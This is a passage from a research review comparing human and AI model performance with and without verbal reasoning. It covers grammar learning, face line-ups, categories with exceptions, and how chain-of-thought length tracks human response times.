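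The models' chains of thought often included a wrong rule. Models were better at applying a rule that Zheng and colleagues gave them than at finding one. On MiniSCAN, a translation task with an invented language, models found the rule and could also apply it in only 5.3% of cases, yet they gave the right answer in 16.7% when using chain-of-thought. They must have reached most of the right answers in some other way.

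Zheng and colleagues think that a model can pick up a pattern from examples without stating it, even when it writes a chain-of-thought. Among the problems that models solved with chain-of-thought, a right direct answer with a wrong stated rule was 3.6 times as common as the reverse on MiniSCAN, and 7.5 times as common on the number lists. People in Reber's task similarly sorted strings correctly without being able to say why. The evidence is indirect, because a right direct answer does not prove that the same process produced the right answer after reasoning.

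Longer reasoning helped some models catch up with direct answering. Across three of the collections, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 26.5% with direct answers, but it used nearly 13 times as many tokens. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored 18.7% and 13.5%.

### Do newer reasoning models still lose accuracy?

The best evidence on a newer model comes from *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, by Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025). They used random grammars with three points and three letters. After each letter, they marked whether the string so far followed the rules. For example, if a string had to contain an even number of a's, the mark would change at every a. A model saw 30 letters and the first 29 marks, and had to supply the last mark.

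The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the prompt also explained what kind of grammar lay behind the marks.

| Model | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 74.2 | 76.4 |
| o3-mini | 72.8 | 74.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 96.7 |

GPT-4o scored 16 points lower when it reasoned, and the explanation did not help, much as the letter-pair hint had helped little in Liu and colleagues' test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score had not dropped in that test, scored 13 points lower with reasoning here. GPT-5, released in August 2025, showed no drop, though it may have reasoned in both conditions. When given an explanation of what kind of rule to look for, it did as well as a program that tried every possible grammar, which scored 96.4%. Without the explanation,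 it did worse than a much simpler program that looked up what had followed the last three symbols earlier in the sequence, which scored 91.1%.

GPT-5's difficulty, then, was working out what kind of rule it was facing. This might also help explain the mixed results in people, since they are more likely to find rules if they have some idea of what to look for. The effect of chain-of-thought also depends on the task. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to complete a string so that it followed the rules, it made no large difference to GPT-4o or GPT-5.

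*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o3-mini on finite-state grammars, telling the models after each answer whether it was right. Both models improved with practice, as people do, and both did better on the simpler grammar, but GPT-4o was more accurate overall. In another experiment, with pairs of invented words, o3-mini rejected almost every new sentence. It often explained that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples exactly, a rule even stricter than GPT-4o's seven-letter requirement. But o3-mini was better at noticing the regular plural ending in an invented language, naming it in 17 of 30 runs, while GPT-4o never did.

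Nobody appears to have rerun Liu and colleagues' grammar task on the strongest models of 2026. Recent related tests, which do not require a model to discover rules, show that reasoning over strings can still go wrong. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B judged whether strings read the same backwards. With four worked examples, it was right 95.2% of the time with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. In *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026), models received the complete rules of a more complex kind of grammar and had to decide whether a string followed them. Even the 2025 reasoning models o3 and o4-mini fell to nearly chance on the larger grammars, and models often wrote less reasoning as the problems became harder.

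## Recognising a face after describing it

A person can convey a string of letters exactly by spelling it out, but an ordinary description of a face fits many other people. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that writing such a description can make the face harder to recognise. Their participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, they spent five minutes either describing the robber's face in writing or doing an unrelated task, and then tried to pick him out from eight similar faces. Of those who had written a description, 38% succeeded, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

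### Two rounds of replication

Later studies often found a smaller effect, so a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan fixed in advance. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) describes two rounds. In the first, participants described the robber immediately after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later. Describing him lowered the share who picked him out by 4 percentage points. In the second, they described him 20 minutes after the video and saw the line-up straight afterwards, as in the original experiment, and describing him lowered the share by 16 points. According to APS's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*, 31 laboratories took part in the first round and 22 of them in the second.

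The first round used the wrong order by accident. In *Turning the Lens*, Schooler (2014) explains that he checked the plan beforehand but overlooked the timing. The team began the second round before analysing any results, so a disappointing finding did not prompt it.

Changing the order altered both the time between seeing the robber and describing him and the time between describing him and seeing the line-up. Schooler points out that police would need to know which interval matters. The harm could affect many witnesses if it grows with the delay before the description, because police rarely interview witnesses immediately. It would affect few if it depends on the line-up following straight after the description.

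*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* used new materials instead of the original video and still found the effect. Both age groups made fewer correct identifications after describing the culprit. But *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a face sometimes improves later recognition.

### Why describing a face can do harm

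One explanation, recoding interference, is that describing a face changes what a person remembers. Someone who writes that the robber had a long nose may later look for a longer nose than the robber had. Another explanation, the processing shift, is that describing a face makes people concentrate on separate features, and they keep doing so in the line-up, where they would do better to look at each face as a whole. On this view, the memory is intact but people don't use it properly. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* (Hatano, Ueno et al., 2015) reviews evidence for both explanations.

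Recoding interference fits the finding that descriptions harm recognition more when experimenters press people for as much detail as possible, and less when they warn people to include only what they are sure of. The processing shift fits the finding that describing a different face, such as a parent's, also makes the robber harder to recognise. Recoding interference does not easily explain this second finding, because mistakes in describing a parent's face should not change the memory of the robber's face.

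Hatano and colleagues showed that the second finding does not rule out recoding interference. They trained a small neural network on simple drawings of faces and on labels such as "drooping eyes". Each label covered two variants, so some faces had identical descriptions. The same 20 internal units handled both pictures and labels. The network reproduced a face less accurately after labelling either that face or a different one. Recoding interference could therefore produce the effect, but the study does not show that it does so in people.

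A third possibility is that describing a face makes people more reluctant to choose anyone. In the replications, people who had described the robber more often said that he was not in the line-up, but they did not pick the wrong man more often. However, in one of the 1990 experiments, which used photographs, participants had to choose a face, and describing it still impaired recognition. *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* found that the impairment did not fade when children waited between the description and the test, although both of the other explanations predicted that it would.

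### Five hundred line-ups of generated faces

Liu and colleagues adapted the experiment for multimodal models. A model saw a picture of a face and had to choose which of five other pictures showed the same person. An image generator produced 500 problems with 2,500 different faces. All the faces in a problem had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, hair length, hair colour and hair type, so a description of only those features would fit every option.

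Guessing would score 20%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 | −11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 | −12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 | −14.4 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 | −2.0 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 | −3.2 |

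All six models did worse with chain-of-thought, although the loss for InternVL2 Llama3 76B was not statistically significant (p = .44). The results for the two InternVL2 models provide little evidence because weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person, which explains how they could score below chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers rose from 11 to 26 out of 500, a loss of 3 percentage points. The best evidence of harm therefore comes from Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which each lost 11 to 14 points.

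In the one failure that Liu and colleagues published, GPT-4o wrote that it would compare features such as hairstyle and visible clothing. It then chose the wrong picture because the ears and hairstyle looked the same. Hairstyle was a poor choice because all the faces in a problem had hair of the same length, colour and type.

### Is this verbal overshadowing?

Hatano and colleagues define verbal overshadowing as harm from describing something that is no longer in view. The first picture stayed in the context window, so the models had access to it throughout. A description could not overwrite their memory of the face, so recoding interference in its original form cannot explain the result. Liu and colleagues tried adding distracting tasks in a pilot, but these either made the answers very erratic or had little effect.

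A model may still undergo something like the processing shift if, after writing down some features, it compares the descriptions and neglects the pictures, much as the models in Zhang's spatial tests followed what they had written. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six models pictures and text that disagreed. The models favoured the more reliable source, but not as strongly as they should have, and many of their answers copied the text.

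A closer human comparison is face matching, in which people judge whether two photographs shown together are of the same person. Attending to separate features often does no harm in this task. Megreya (2018), in *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching*, found that telling people to compare faces one feature at a time did not change their accuracy. Telling them to look at each face as a whole made them faster but less accurate, the opposite of what we would expect from the processing shift. *Identity in the spotlight* reports that professional face examiners also prefer to compare features slowly.

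But the choice of feature matters. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, Megreya and Bindemann (2018) asked students in Qatar to concentrate on one feature when matching faces. With Arab faces, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.9% when students were told to compare eyebrows, and fell from 82.8% to 74.8% when they were told to compare ears. Comparing eyes made no reliable difference. With Caucasian faces, the instructions lowered accuracy on average. GPT-4o's reliance on ears and hairstyle may be a similar mistake, though a single example cannot show how often it happened.

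These students compared features without having to describe them. In *Let's talk about faces*, people worked in pairs. Each person saw one photograph, and the pair had to decide by talking whether the two photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, 10% less than people who could see both photographs. They also did slightly worse on a later matching test with both faces in view, although they may have been tired. So talking about faces might make people somewhat worse at matching them even when nobody has to remember them, but the evidence is much weaker than for line-ups.

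The way Liu and colleagues made the pictures raises another doubt. Their image generator tended to change details such as the nose or ears when asked for a second picture of the same person, so they had it draw both matching pictures side by side in a single image. They then made the wrong options from the correct one, keeping its pose and style. Even so, the matching pictures may share clothing, lighting or colouring that the wrong options lack. A model answering directly could use those similarities, while one that wrote about facial features might overlook them. The drop in score would then reflect a reduced ability to match pictures and might have little to do with recognising faces.

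### Easier faces and a simpler question

If chain-of-thought does harm because words cannot distinguish similar faces, it should do less harm when the faces have different descriptions. A model that writes "an old man with curly grey hair" could rule out most of the options. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 problems of this kind. It scored 61% with direct answers and 32% with chain-of-thought, a fall of 29 points, which was larger than the 12.8-point fall in the main test.

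The team reasonably took this as a sign that the harm extends to other versions of the task. But it fits poorly with their explanation that language is ill-suited to faces, because the loss was larger where a simple description should have helped most. With 100 questions, the drop is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so it may not really be larger than in the main test, though there is no sign that it was smaller. GPT-4o's direct answers were also no better than before, which suggests that confusion between similar faces was not its main difficulty.

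GPT-4o may have lost track of which picture was which while it wrote. To check this, Liu and colleagues showed it only two pictures at a time and asked whether both were of the same person. Accuracy fell from 72% to 62%. They concluded that the order of the pictures was not the cause, but a difference of 10 points on 100 questions could easily be chance.

*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* notes that verbal overshadowing is most likely in people whose perceptual skill exceeds their ability to describe what they perceive. Models may not have this gap for simple shapes. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model given only written descriptions matched shapes about as accurately as when it saw the pictures. Faces seem to be different, because GPT-4o's 64% with direct answers must have depended on more than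 the seven features that all the options shared.

### Does reasoning still make newer models see worse?

Tests with other kinds of pictures suggest that chain-of-thought often makes models slightly worse at perception but better at problems that need several steps. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared direct answering with chain-of-thought in models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL. Chain-of-thought lowered average scores by 4.6% for locating objects and 4.8% for counting them, but raised scores by 6.1% for mathematics problems with pictures. It also raised scores by 4.9% on questions about several images, where models tended to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions. Describing pictures can therefore help a model compare them if the descriptions contain what the question requires.

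The same researchers searched the chain-of-thought for doubts about what the image showed, such as a remark that the model should double-check it. These doubts became steadily rarer as the chain-of-thought went on. Doubts about the reasoning itself were most common around the middle.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, examined where models direct their attention, meaning how strongly the computation draws on each part of the context window. A model divides a picture into patches, so they calculated

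focus = average attention to patches in the relevant region / average attention to all patches.

A model's focus on part of a picture is how much attention each patch there receives, on average, relative to the average patch in the whole picture. If the patches of a shop sign receive three times the average, the focus on the sign is 3. Across seven models and 1,450 questions about text in pictures, focus on the relevant region was higher when the models answered correctly. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered both focus and accuracy, while prompts that guided them to the relevant region raised both. Most of the wrong answers described the picture mostly correctly but included irrelevant details. When Peng and colleagues adjusted the models' attention directly, scores on several benchmarks rose by 1 to 6 points, so the loss of focus was probably one cause of the errors.

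A model can also find the right answer and then abandon it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted five multimodal reasoning models after every step and made them answer. On one set of questions about images, VL-Rethinker scored almost the same without reasoning (62.7%) as with it (63.0%). But on 13.7% of the questions, its final answer was wrong even though it would have answered correctly at some earlier point. Some of these early answers must have been lucky guesses, since a model that often changes its answer will sometimes land on the right one. But lucky guesses should be rarer on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, and the reversals were more common there (24% against 11%). Faulty logic and misreadings of the picture caused most of the reversals.

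The newest results on comparing pictures are more favourable to reasoning. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six recent models could tell, from online shops' photographs and descriptions, if two listings were for the same product. Each model was run with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised overall scores by 5.0 to 13.8 points, and all six models improved by 11 to 31 points on questions about visual differences between products. The task closest to recognising a face was judging whether two pictures showed exactly the same version of a product. On that task, three models improved with reasoning, two got worse and one stayed the same.

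Reasoning helped less with recognising fine details in a single picture. Three of the models lost 4 or 5 points, two did not change and one gained 18. Each loss was only four or five questions out of 93, which is weak evidence of harm. *Sage-Med* (2026) found clearer evidence of harm in four pairs of Qwen3-VL models. The versions with reasoning did better than the ordinary versions on medical reasoning, but worse on two categories of image perception.

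This evidence comes from pictures of products rather than faces, and from models much newer than GPT-4o. Still, the large gains in finding differences make it doubtful that chain-of-thought generally prevents models from comparing pictures.

### Letting a model look again

Some models can now crop or enlarge part of a picture while they reason and use the result as a new image. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) credits OpenAI's o3 with popularising this approach, known as thinking with images. In *Learning to Look Again* (2026), a method that lets a model examine a selected region again raised InternVL2.5-8B's average score on six tests from 52.3 to 64.3. Three other cropping methods reached between 54.4 and 57.2.

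Some of these gains don't depend on seeing more. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) points out that DeepEyes, a system designed to zoom in on pictures, already improved strongly when trained with written reasoning but without the extra images. Training a model to use a zoom tool can also make it better at answering without the tool.

*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) examined cases in which zooming had clearly helped. The researchers tested whether the model could have done as well by reusing its first encoding of the region instead of processing the enlarged picture. Reuse explained the smallest share of the cases. Showing the same image again also did little in Zhang's spatial tests, so a second look seems most useful when it supplies detail that the first one missed.

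Cropping also takes time. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce special tokens that stand for parts of an image instead of running a separate cropping tool. Its throughput was 1.7 to 3.6 times that of models that used such tools, with competitive accuracy.

Enlarging large, clear portraits like those in the face task may add little. Directing the model to a useful part of the face might help more, as the eyebrow instruction helped the students in Qatar and region-guided prompts helped the models that Peng and colleagues tested.

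## Learning categories when the rule has exceptions

Describing a face can lead people to rely on features that do not identify it. Explaining why something belongs to a category can mislead them in a similar way when the obvious rule has exceptions. The list below, from the model version of the task, contains ten vehicles in two classes. A learner sees each vehicle's licence plate, description, transmission, seat covers and number of doors. The last three features are unrelated to the class.

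| Licence plate | Description | Class | Climate rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | A | A |
| B34EFG | Made in Norway | A | A |
| C45HIJ | Used in mountain climbing | A | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | A | B (wrong) |
| E67NOP | Has treads | A | A |
| F78QRS | Heavily insulated | B | A (wrong) |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | B | B |
| H90WXY | Has wheels | B | B |
| J12ZAB | Lightly insulated | B | B |
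| K23CDE | Used on safaris | B | B |

The rule that Class A vehicles suit cold climates and Class B vehicles suit warm ones is correct for eight of the ten vehicles. The plates follow no pattern, so they are useless on the first pass through the list. But a learner who remembers each plate's class will get all ten right from the second pass onwards.

### Explaining compared with thinking aloud

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, gave 240 people lists of this kind, with colours instead of plates and the made-up names Dax and Kez instead of the classes. Participants classified each vehicle, saw the right answer, and then studied the vehicle for seven seconds. While studying, some explained aloud why it might be a Dax or a Kez, and others said whatever they were thinking. Everyone repeated the list until they got all ten right in one pass or had completed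 15 passes.

When the climate rule had two exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never completed a pass without errors, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the rule had no exceptions, the people who explained learned slightly faster, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .16). Both groups talked while they studied, so the harm came from explaining rather than from talking.

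Afterwards, Williams and colleagues tested what people had learned about each feature. Those who had explained knew more about the climate features and less about the colours, whether or not the rule had exceptions. When a new vehicle combined a colour from one category with a climate feature from the other, they more often classified it by the climate feature. A general loss of attention would not account for this change in what people learned. A computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings of what participants said, so these tests are the main evidence of how explaining affected them.

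In the second experiment, 164 people had to learn which of ten imaginary individuals often gave to charity. Each individual had a unique name and photograph, and an age and personality trait that each followed a pattern. One group explained each individual's behaviour while studying it. The other group knew they would have to explain it later, so both groups had reason to believe that explanations existed.

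Once again, explaining led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions and made no clear difference when they had none. People who explained were already doing worse on the exceptions by the second pass and were still doing worse on the fifth, even though they had seen the right answer every time. Explaining may have hurt performance more on the exceptions than on the other cases, but this is less certain (p = .054).

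Williams and colleagues start from the philosophical idea that a good explanation shows how something fits a broad pattern. On their account, people who try to explain something therefore look for such patterns and neglect details that belong to only one case. The instructions referred to a single vehicle or individual, so their wording did not point towards patterns. The account also suggests that explaining often helps because many things worth learning do follow broad patterns.

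When people are explaining a pattern, exceptions might bother them simply because exceptions lead to wrong predictions. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, tested this with eight imaginary creatures that ate either flies or crabs. Most fly-eaters lived on land and most crab-eaters lived in water. For some participants, the two exceptions were newborns, so habitat and age together predicted every creature's diet. A less obvious rule, based on whether the snout pointed up or down, had no exceptions.

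In both of Kon and Lombrozo's experiments, people who explained found the snout rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts. Explaining therefore seems to make people want a simple rule without exceptions, even if a more complicated one already predicts perfectly. But the evidence is limited because the difference was not significant in either experiment among participants who saw newborn exceptions.

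### The same vehicles, up to 15 times

Liu and colleagues made 240 lists of ten vehicles. A model saw one vehicle at a time, chose a class, and learned whether it was right. The order of the vehicles changed on every pass through the list, and the earlier questions, answers and feedback stayed in the context window. The test ended when the model got all ten right in one pass, or after 15 passes. The table shows the average number of passes.

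| Model | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

A learner with perfect memory would normally need two passes, so the models were close to optimal when they answered directly. With chain-of-thought, the two Claude models needed more than twice as many passes, and GPT-4o often had not finished after 15.

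On the first pass, however, GPT-4o did better with chain-of-thought. The climate rule is the only useful guide to a vehicle the model has not seen, and reasoning evidently helped it find the rule. On a test with new vehicles, the rule would have been right about 80% of the time, while remembering old plates would have been no better than guessing. Chain-of-thought did harm because the task was to learn these ten particular vehicles.

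### Stuck at eight out of ten

GPT-4o's direct answers were all correct by the second or third pass. With chain-of-thought, it still got only about eight out of ten right after 15 passes. Relying on the climate rule would produce this result, because the score would rise to eight and stay there. If the model had been slowly memorising the plates, its score would have kept improving, and if it had been guessing, it would have averaged five.

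Random mistakes could also average two per pass, but they would have allowed GPT-4o to finish sooner. If a model has an 80% chance of classifying each vehicle correctly, its chance of a perfect pass is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about one in nine. With a limit of 15 passes, it would need on average

(1 − 0.893¹⁵)/0.107 ≈ 7.6 passes.

GPT-4o needed 12.5, so its mistakes were probably not random. Liu and colleagues report only average accuracy. Counting how often GPT-4o misclassified the two exceptions would show more directly whether it was following the rule.

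The length of the reasoning may have lowered accuracy further. Every pass added ten more chains of thought to the context window, which put more text between a plate and its earlier appearances. Zheng and colleagues found that even irrelevant text between the examples and the answer tends to lower accuracy. But distance alone doesn't explain why the score settled at the accuracy of the climate rule.

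### Telling the model to check the plates

Liu and colleagues then made the task easier by replacing each plate with a "license plate type" of 0 or 1. Class A vehicles always had type 0 and Class B vehicles always had type 1, so the type alone determined the class. GPT-4o needed an average of 1.84 passes when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought, it had no perfect pass within the seven-pass limit in 29 of 30 runs.

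This result does not fit the human account very well. If reasoning had made GPT-4o look for the broadest pattern, it should have preferred the plate type, which had no exceptions, just as people in Kon and Lombrozo's experiments tended to prefer the snout rule. GPT-4o may instead have favoured details that seemed meaningful, since a link between jungles and a type of vehicle makes more sense than an arbitrary link between the number 0 and Class A.

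The one chain-of-thought that Liu and colleagues published for this task gives this idea some support. GPT-4o's reasoning covered the vehicle's use in jungles, automatic transmission, cloth seats and two doors, but not its plate. It also included speculation that "Class A" might mean heavy commercial vehicles, an association that the names Dax and Kez would not have suggested. However, the example comes from the second question of the first pass, when the plate could not yet have helped.

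Liu and colleagues then restored the original plates and added different instructions to the prompt. The table shows how GPT-4o did with each instruction, again with up to 15 passes.

| Added instruction | Average passes, direct answering | Average passes, chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the plate and ignore the other features | 4.17 | 10.47 | 11 of 30 |
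| Check whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, and keep track | 2.2 | 3.6 | 14 of 15 |
| Both instructions together | 2 | 2 | 15 of 15 |

Liu and colleagues describe the improvement from 12.5 to 10.47 passes as statistically significant, but the interval they give for the second figure, 8.19 to 12.74, includes 12.5. The average also combines two very different groups of runs. If each of the 19 failed runs counted as 15 passes, which fits the published interval, the 11 successful runs took only about 2.6 passes each, so GPT-4o learned the list almost immediately once it started using the plates.

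The instruction to look for matching plates nearly closed the gap, and the two instructions together removed it. GPT-4o could therefore do the task while writing a chain-of-thought, and it had failed because of its default approach rather than a fixed limit. In the artificial grammar task, telling it to use letter pairs had helped much less, perhaps because finding and checking letter pairs is harder than matching a plate. To use this remedy, whoever writes the prompt must already know which detail matters.

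The difficulty people had may also be a habit. Almost half of those who explained achieved a perfect pass, and Williams and colleagues did not test whether advice to remember the colours would have helped the rest.

### How closely the two experiments match

People explained each vehicle after learning its category, whereas the models reasoned before choosing a class. Liu and colleagues consider the two roughly equivalent, because a model can reason about earlier feedback when it makes its next choice. But a person who has to explain why a jungle vehicle is a Dax must deal with the exception, while a model can go on to the next vehicle without accounting for the one it got wrong.

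The comparison groups also differed. People in the vehicle experiment either explained or thought aloud, while the models either wrote out their reasoning or gave only the answer. The human result therefore isolates the effect of explaining much better than the model result does.

Williams and colleagues also switched a randomly chosen pair of climate features on every pass, so only the colour reliably identified a vehicle. The models' lists seem to have kept the same exceptions throughout. If so, a model could have succeeded without using the plates, by remembering that the jungle vehicle belonged to Class A. This makes GPT-4o's failure with chain-of-thought more surprising, especially since the right answers were still in its context window.

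### Exceptions in other tests

Other studies have found that models struggle when examples do not all fit one rule. *Patterns Over Principles* (2025) reports that models given some misleading examples either fell back on familiar patterns or kept changing the rule they proposed. Williams and colleagues suspected that people in their charity experiment did something similar, switching between age and personality when one failed. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) sorted the errors that models made only when they reasoned before answering. Misapplying or overgeneralising a rule was one of five types, and no single type accounted for most of the errors. Reasoning models also did worse than non-reasoning models at finding the hidden game rules that Jin and colleagues used.

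Reasoning can make models worse at handling exceptions even when they are given the rule. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models draw conclusions from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Among models that scored above 75% with direct answers, chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by an average of 11.14%, though the effect varied greatly between models (standard deviation 15.74%). The prompts stated the generalisations, so the drop cannot come from a failure to learn them.

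Newer models can learn at least some rules with exceptions from examples. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on text adventures with hidden rules. In one, a guardian's class determined which size of weapon would defeat it, unless the guardian was a chirurgeon (a surgeon), who always required a "great" weapon. Unlike the exceptions among the vehicles, this exception followed a rule of its own.

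GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B solved such tasks more efficiently as the examples came closer to being enough to identify the rule. Their scores then levelled off, even as more examples were added. This suggests that they had learned the rule and were not just benefiting from more text. The seven people who tried a sample of the tasks did better than the strongest model, by 13% on a score for solving tasks in few attempts and by 30% on stating the rule.

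Some models in *HERO'S JOURNEY* did fairly well on the tasks even though they could hardly state the rules, probably in part because they copied weapons from the examples. In a task where the guardian's class determined whether its role affected the weapon's size or its colour, the two models' success followed the chance of picking the right weapon at random from the examples, and did not rise steadily as the examples revealed more of the rule. The study did not compare direct answering with chain-of-thought on learning these exceptions, so it cannot show whether newer models have lost GPT-4o's habit.

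## Do the same problems take people and models longer?

The six experiments compare accuracy with and without verbal reasoning. Another way to look for shared limits is to let a model reason through every problem and check whether it writes the most on the problems that take people longest.

The most discussed study of this kind, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, appeared in November 2025. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared people's response times on seven kinds of problem with the number of tokens in DeepSeek-R1's chain-of-thought. They counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on how much work the model does, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Problems that took people longer tended to take the model more tokens, and the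 team found the same pattern in five other open reasoning models.

The problem counts in the table come from later studies that reused the material. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) is the source for the grid puzzles, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) is the source for the rest. The two Wangs are different people.

| Task | What it involves | Problems |
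|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals | Addition and subtraction | 84 |
| Arithmetic in words | The same, with the numbers in words | 84 |
| Syllogisms | Deductive logic | 32 |
| Formal logic | Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 |
| Relational reasoning | Working out one relation from others | 84 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judging causes in short stories | 144 |
| ARC | Finding the rule that changes one coloured grid into another | 400 |

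### What the correlations measure

A correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Researchers usually take the logarithms of the times and token counts first, so that a doubling counts equally for short and long problems. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two logarithms for problem i, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then over n problems

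r = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ)/n.

The correlation coefficient, r, lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Within the seven tasks, r ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, so the length of the chain-of-thought accounted for between 12% and 79% of the variation in people's times. The coefficient does not depend on absolute amounts, so it would have been the same if DeepSeek-R1 had written ten times as much on every problem.

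De Varda (2025) reports an average correlation between people and models of 0.57 within tasks, 0.97 across the seven task averages, and 0.92 across all the problems pooled together. The two higher figures mostly reflect large differences between kinds of task. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and the grid puzzles took the most, so even a rough guess at each task's difficulty would produce a high correlation. The correlations within a task are a stricter test, because the model has to match people on which sums or which syllogisms take longer.

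Even within a task, a correlation can arise simply because some problems have more text. People need longer to read them, and a model may write more when it has more to go over. Researchers can remove this influence with a partial correlation, which asks whether problems that take people longer than their length would predict also draw more text from the model than their length would predict. Let T be human time, M the model's token count and L the length of the problem. Then

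r(T, M given L) = [r(T,M) − r(T,L) × r(M,L)] / √([1 − r(T,L)²] × [1 − r(M,L)²]).

In one recent experiment, r(T,L) was 0.669. If r(M,L) were 0.5, length alone would produce a correlation of 0.669 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33 between human time and tokens. A raw correlation of 0.60 would shrink to 0.41 after controlling for length.

### Choosing the best explanation

The figure of 0.669 comes from Arthur (2026), *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means choosing the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. In one of the 160 problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The reader must choose between two explanations, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the second is better.

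Arthur chose this task because a model might recognise a hard syllogism by its form. People find "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" easy and "some A are not B, all C are B, so some A are not C" harder, and a model could have learned to write more whenever the second pattern appears. The stories have no such pattern. Arthur also kept only problems whose two explanations differed in length by at most one word.

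The 120 participants each answered 40 problems. After controlling for length, their average times correlated with the models' token counts at 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.229 for Qwen3-32B, with five other reasoning models in between. People's times are noisy, so no model could predict them perfectly. Arthur estimated that GPT-OSS-120B accounted for 35% of the variation that a perfect predictor could have explained.

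DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was prompted to think step by step, reached 0.197. DeepSeek-R1's 0.327 was not significantly higher (p = .217), so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the agreement depends on training a model to reason at length.

The length of a single chain-of-thought is noisy too. When Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times with some randomness in its choice of words and averaged the token counts, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Studies that run each problem once may therefore underestimate the agreement between people and models.

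People and models also tended to fail on the same stories. Human accuracy was 82.5% on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models had not simply memorised the answers. But people did no better than guessing on the stories DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, so some of those stories may have had two reasonable explanations.

### Judgements with no right answer

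If training rewards models for answers that a program can check, they might use effort in a human-like way only on problems with such answers. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026; first released in August 2025) tested this with content moderation. Each of 1,854 people read 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

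Davidson set the difficulty in advance. The choice is easy when one post contains a racist slur and the other a mild insult, but when both contain the same slur, the reader has to look at other things, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models' chains of thought were from 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) longer. Because Davidson varied the posts at random, this is good evidence that the same feature of the task slowed people down and made the models write more.

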